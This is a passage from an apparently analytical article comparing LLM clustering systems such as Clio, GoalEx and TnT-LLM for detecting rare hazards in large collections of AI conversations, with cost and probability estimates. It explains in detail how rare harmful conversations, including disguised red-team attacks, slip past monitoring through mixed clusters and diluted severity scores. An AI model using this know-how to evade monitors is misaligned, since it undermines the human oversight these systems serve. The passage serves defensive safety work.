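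Smaller clusters would help more than a better labelling model. In a cluster of 10, the eight conversations involving the hazard would be the majority and should determine the name. Dividing 100,000 conversations into clusters of this size would produce 10,000 labels, which would cost roughly $190 in 2024 prices if Claude still read 50 outside summaries for each. K-means would also have to group the eight together, and an ordinary run's minimum cluster sizes could remove the cluster afterwards.

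GoalEx needs a model to propose a description that matches the hazard. A context window of 16,000 tokens, which was typical in 2023, would hold about 120 summaries of 100 tokens at the 75% limit. Four prompts of that size would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of the eight conversations. With a window of a million tokens, four prompts could hold 30,000 summaries, and the chance would be 94%. But each prompt would ask for only eight descriptions to cover 7,500 summaries, of which on average 0.6 would involve the hazard, so the model would be unlikely to mention it.

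If the model does propose the description, small errors in checking it against 100,000 texts matter. If the checking model wrongly answers yes for 0.1% of the other texts, it produces about 100 false matches, and fewer than one match in 13 is real. It can also miss real cases. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* tested Flan-T5-XL, a small model from 2022, on encyclopedia articles. Given the correct topics, the model recognized 99% of the articles about athletes but 26% of those about artists. It averaged 61% over 14 topics, and at that rate it would find about five of the eight conversations. A current model should make both kinds of error much less often.

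The description then has to be selected. It is worth 8 if no other category covers these conversations and −4 if one does, while a common activity can easily be worth thousands.

### What each search costs

For 100,000 conversations, Clio needs 100,000 summaries, while GoalEx with 30 candidates makes 3 million judgements. The next table assumes TnT-LLM uses samples the same size as those in its experiment.

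| System | Texts a language model reads one at a time | Other calls to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Clio | 100,000 | About 1,000 to label base clusters, and 1,100 to place clusters under parents |
| TnT-LLM | 34,700 (5,800 to summarize, 28,900 to label) | 29 to draft and update the categories |
| GoalEx | 3,000,000 | 4 to propose candidates |

At Claude 3 Haiku's 2024 price, Clio's summaries cost $45. GoalEx's judgements would cost around $790 if the model read the full conversation each time, or about $160 if it read summaries, including the cost of writing them. Putting all 30 descriptions in one prompt would reduce the cost for full conversations to perhaps $55, but might make the answers less accurate. The GoalEx experiments checked one description at a time.

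*Taxi* describes another way to make these judgements cheaper, which is to use decision models. These models answer a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question with probabilities and don't write any text. They can also answer "none of these". *Taxi* rates their cost per item as medium, compared with high for a generative language model and low for embeddings. It describes this option as still experimental because it has not been tested throughout the system.

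The designs also differ in how much work follows a discovery. Once an analyst has described a new hazard, GoalEx can check the description against the whole collection with another 100,000 judgements. TnT-LLM needs new labels and a retrained classifier. In Clio, the analyst can turn the description into a screening question and read the conversations that match. A text search takes almost no work and is worth trying first, but it will miss conversations that describe the hazard in different words.

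### The designs side by side

The table adds three other systems, since they lose rare hazards at different points.

| Design | Groups by | Must every text have a place? | How it nests | Where a rare hazard disappears | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Similar answers to one question | Yes | Upward, from labels | In the name of a mixed cluster, or under a broad parent | Many accounts doing the same thing |
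| TnT-LLM | Categories written from a sample | No, it has "Other" | Downward, by rerunning inside categories | Outside the sample, or in an update that ignores it | Measuring common uses over time |
| GoalEx | Descriptions checked on every text | No | Downward, by rerunning inside categories | At selection, if anyone proposed it | Grouping by one stated aspect |
| Urania | Similar summaries, with noise added | No, it skips small clusters | It doesn't | In the noise, or for lack of a keyword | Publishing common behavior safely |
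| TaxCE | Separate points within a text | Yes, each point | Upward, then checks each path | At the minimum support for a concept | Complaints that people state openly |
| EvoTaxo | Similar proposals for changing a tree | No | By editing an existing tree | In an existing category that seems to fit | Harms that build up over time |

An analyst who suspects coordinated abuse has good reason to start with Clio. GoalEx is more attractive for finding an unfamiliar harm in a small collection of red-team attacks, because checking every text is practical and the analyst can read the rejected candidates. TnT-LLM is the weakest choice for a first search, although its "Other" category can be useful. With any of these designs, analysts can improve their chances of finding hazards by changing the input or what they read first.

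### Filtering before clustering

Suppose a screening question removes 95% of the irrelevant conversations and keeps 90% of those that involve the hazard. About 5,000 conversations would remain, including seven of the eight relevant ones. Sharma and colleagues kept about 90% of the relevant conversations, though they knew what to ask about.

Filtering helps Clio only if the clusters also become smaller. With 50 clusters of 100 conversations, the seven conversations would make up at most 7% of their cluster, and its name would still not reflect them. With 500 clusters of 10, they could make up 70%. Filtering makes these smaller clusters practical, since 500 clusters need half as many labels as the original run.

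*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) studied AI models' replies to simulated users in crisis and clustered only the 51,693 replies that a classifier had labelled as making things worse. K-means and GPT-5-mini produced 15 named groups, which averaged about 3,400 replies. The largest, about minimizing emotional distress, had 11,430. The labels describe common failures well, but groups this large would hide a rare one. Eight replies with an unusual fault would have been too few to form their own cluster, because the minimum size was 50, and the label of a larger group would not have described their fault.

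TnT-LLM gains more, because it could read all 5,000 summaries in 25 batches, which would raise the chance that at least two of the seven appear in the same batch from 0.3% to about 60%. GoalEx would need 150,000 judgements instead of 3 million. A false-match rate of 0.1% would add five wrong texts to the seven real ones, and a person could separate them in minutes.

After filtering, a language model could also do the grouping itself. In the study of unknown failures, the researchers used embeddings to form eight coarse clusters, and GPT-5.6 Sol then grouped the failures in each cluster by how developers would mitigate them. Grouping by mitigation is sensible for a list of hazards because two attacks that look alike may need different fixes. The model can also form a group that contains only a tiny share of the failures, whereas k-means in effect requires a minimum share.

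A broad screening question, such as "Could this conversation lead to someone getting hurt?", is less likely to remove conversations involving an unlisted harm than a question about a specific harm. However, a model may still answer no when the conversation involves friendly messages to a widower.

Filtering by topic requires fewer assumptions. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for the problems they studied in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. An analyst looking for emotional harms could therefore leave out software conversations and miss little, but one looking for hazards involving malicious code would need to include them.

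### Asking several questions

A fairer test of Clio would be to ask of each of the twelve attacks, "What would happen to the person affected?" In four, someone would lose money. In another four, someone's property would be entered. In three, someone would be frightened or humiliated, and in one, number 7, someone would lose contact with friends. With five clusters, number 7 would have a good chance of getting its own. If the question were about the disguise instead, number 7 would be grouped with the other four attacks that use fictional settings.

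Sharma and colleagues rated and described conversations in seven ways, including whether users treated Claude as an authority. In one resulting cluster, users called Claude "Master" or something similar and asked its permission for basic decisions. Clustering by descriptions of the task would probably have split these conversations up by subject, since they covered daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety.

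If each question had a 30% chance of bringing the eight conversations together, there would be a 66% chance that at least one of three independent questions did so. The real chance would be lower, because the same model writes all the answers and may overlook the same thing each time. Someone also has to think of a question that reveals the hazard, but "What would happen to the person affected?" is much easier to think of than the hazard itself.

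Combinations of answers may reveal more than the separate trees. Clio lets analysts break a cluster down by another facet. A cluster about dialogue for novels would look harmless by itself, but an analyst could notice that in a few of its conversations the person affected loses contact with friends.

### Reading the uncovered texts

With coverage above 99.5%, TnT-LLM would leave fewer than 500 of 100,000 conversations in "Other". A person could read 500 summaries in under an hour and a half, at ten seconds each. At its average coverage, GoalEx would leave 34,000, which would take about 94 hours to read at the same rate.

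There is some evidence that returning to texts that no category covers recovers missing categories. When GoalEx ran five rounds of proposals instead of one, its score rose from 48 to 70 for news topics and from 60 to 71 for encyclopedia topics. On a simpler collection with four topics, the score fell from 88 to 87. However, the recovered topics were large, whereas eight conversations among 34,000 are only one in 4,250.

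Clio assigns every conversation to a cluster, but analysts could still read the 500 conversations farthest from their cluster centers. Tamkin and colleagues don't report trying this.

In the worked example, all three systems found a place for number 7, so it would have been missing from any list of leftovers.

### Ranking by severity instead of size

Researchers often present the largest clusters first, which is the wrong order for finding hazards. *When Agents Talk* (2026) studied posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 98 clusters. The main table lists the 15 largest, and the map leaves 68 smaller ones unlabelled, although an appendix names them all. To find the most severe posts, the researchers used a classifier to rate every post for risk rather than relying on cluster size. A cybersecurity expert then read the posts in the highest category for signs of problems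 such as stolen passwords and malicious code.

Ranking clusters by their average concern score would still hide the eight conversations. If those eight score 5 and the other 92 in their cluster score 1, the cluster averages 1.32 and ranks below a cluster of mildly heated political arguments that all score 2.

Counting the scores of 4 and 5 works much better. If a model wrongly gives such a score to 1% of harmless conversations, a harmless cluster of 100 will have one on average. The chance that it has eight or more is about 1 in 100,000, so the hazard should be at or near the top of a list of 1,000 clusters. In practice, mistakes concentrate in certain topics, as those of Anthropic's classifiers did in Dungeons & Dragons conversations, so a few harmless clusters would rank just as high. If the eight conversations are scattered across clusters, the counts can't be used to tell them from false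 alarms.

Analysts can avoid that last problem by rating the conversations before grouping them. Sharma and colleagues wrote and clustered separate descriptions for each level of severity, so mild cases could not dilute the severe ones. In the example, the eight conversations would be grouped with about 1,000 false alarms instead of 100,000 mostly harmless texts. If that smaller set were split into 100 clusters of about ten, the eight could make up most of one cluster.

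All of this depends on the rating. Clio's scale gives potential self-harm as its example of a 4 and explicit threats of violence or illegal activities as its example of a 5. Friendly messages to a lonely widower resemble neither, so number 7 could easily score 1 or 2. Rating the consequences of someone using the reply, instead of how alarming the conversation sounds, would give number 7 a better chance of a high score.
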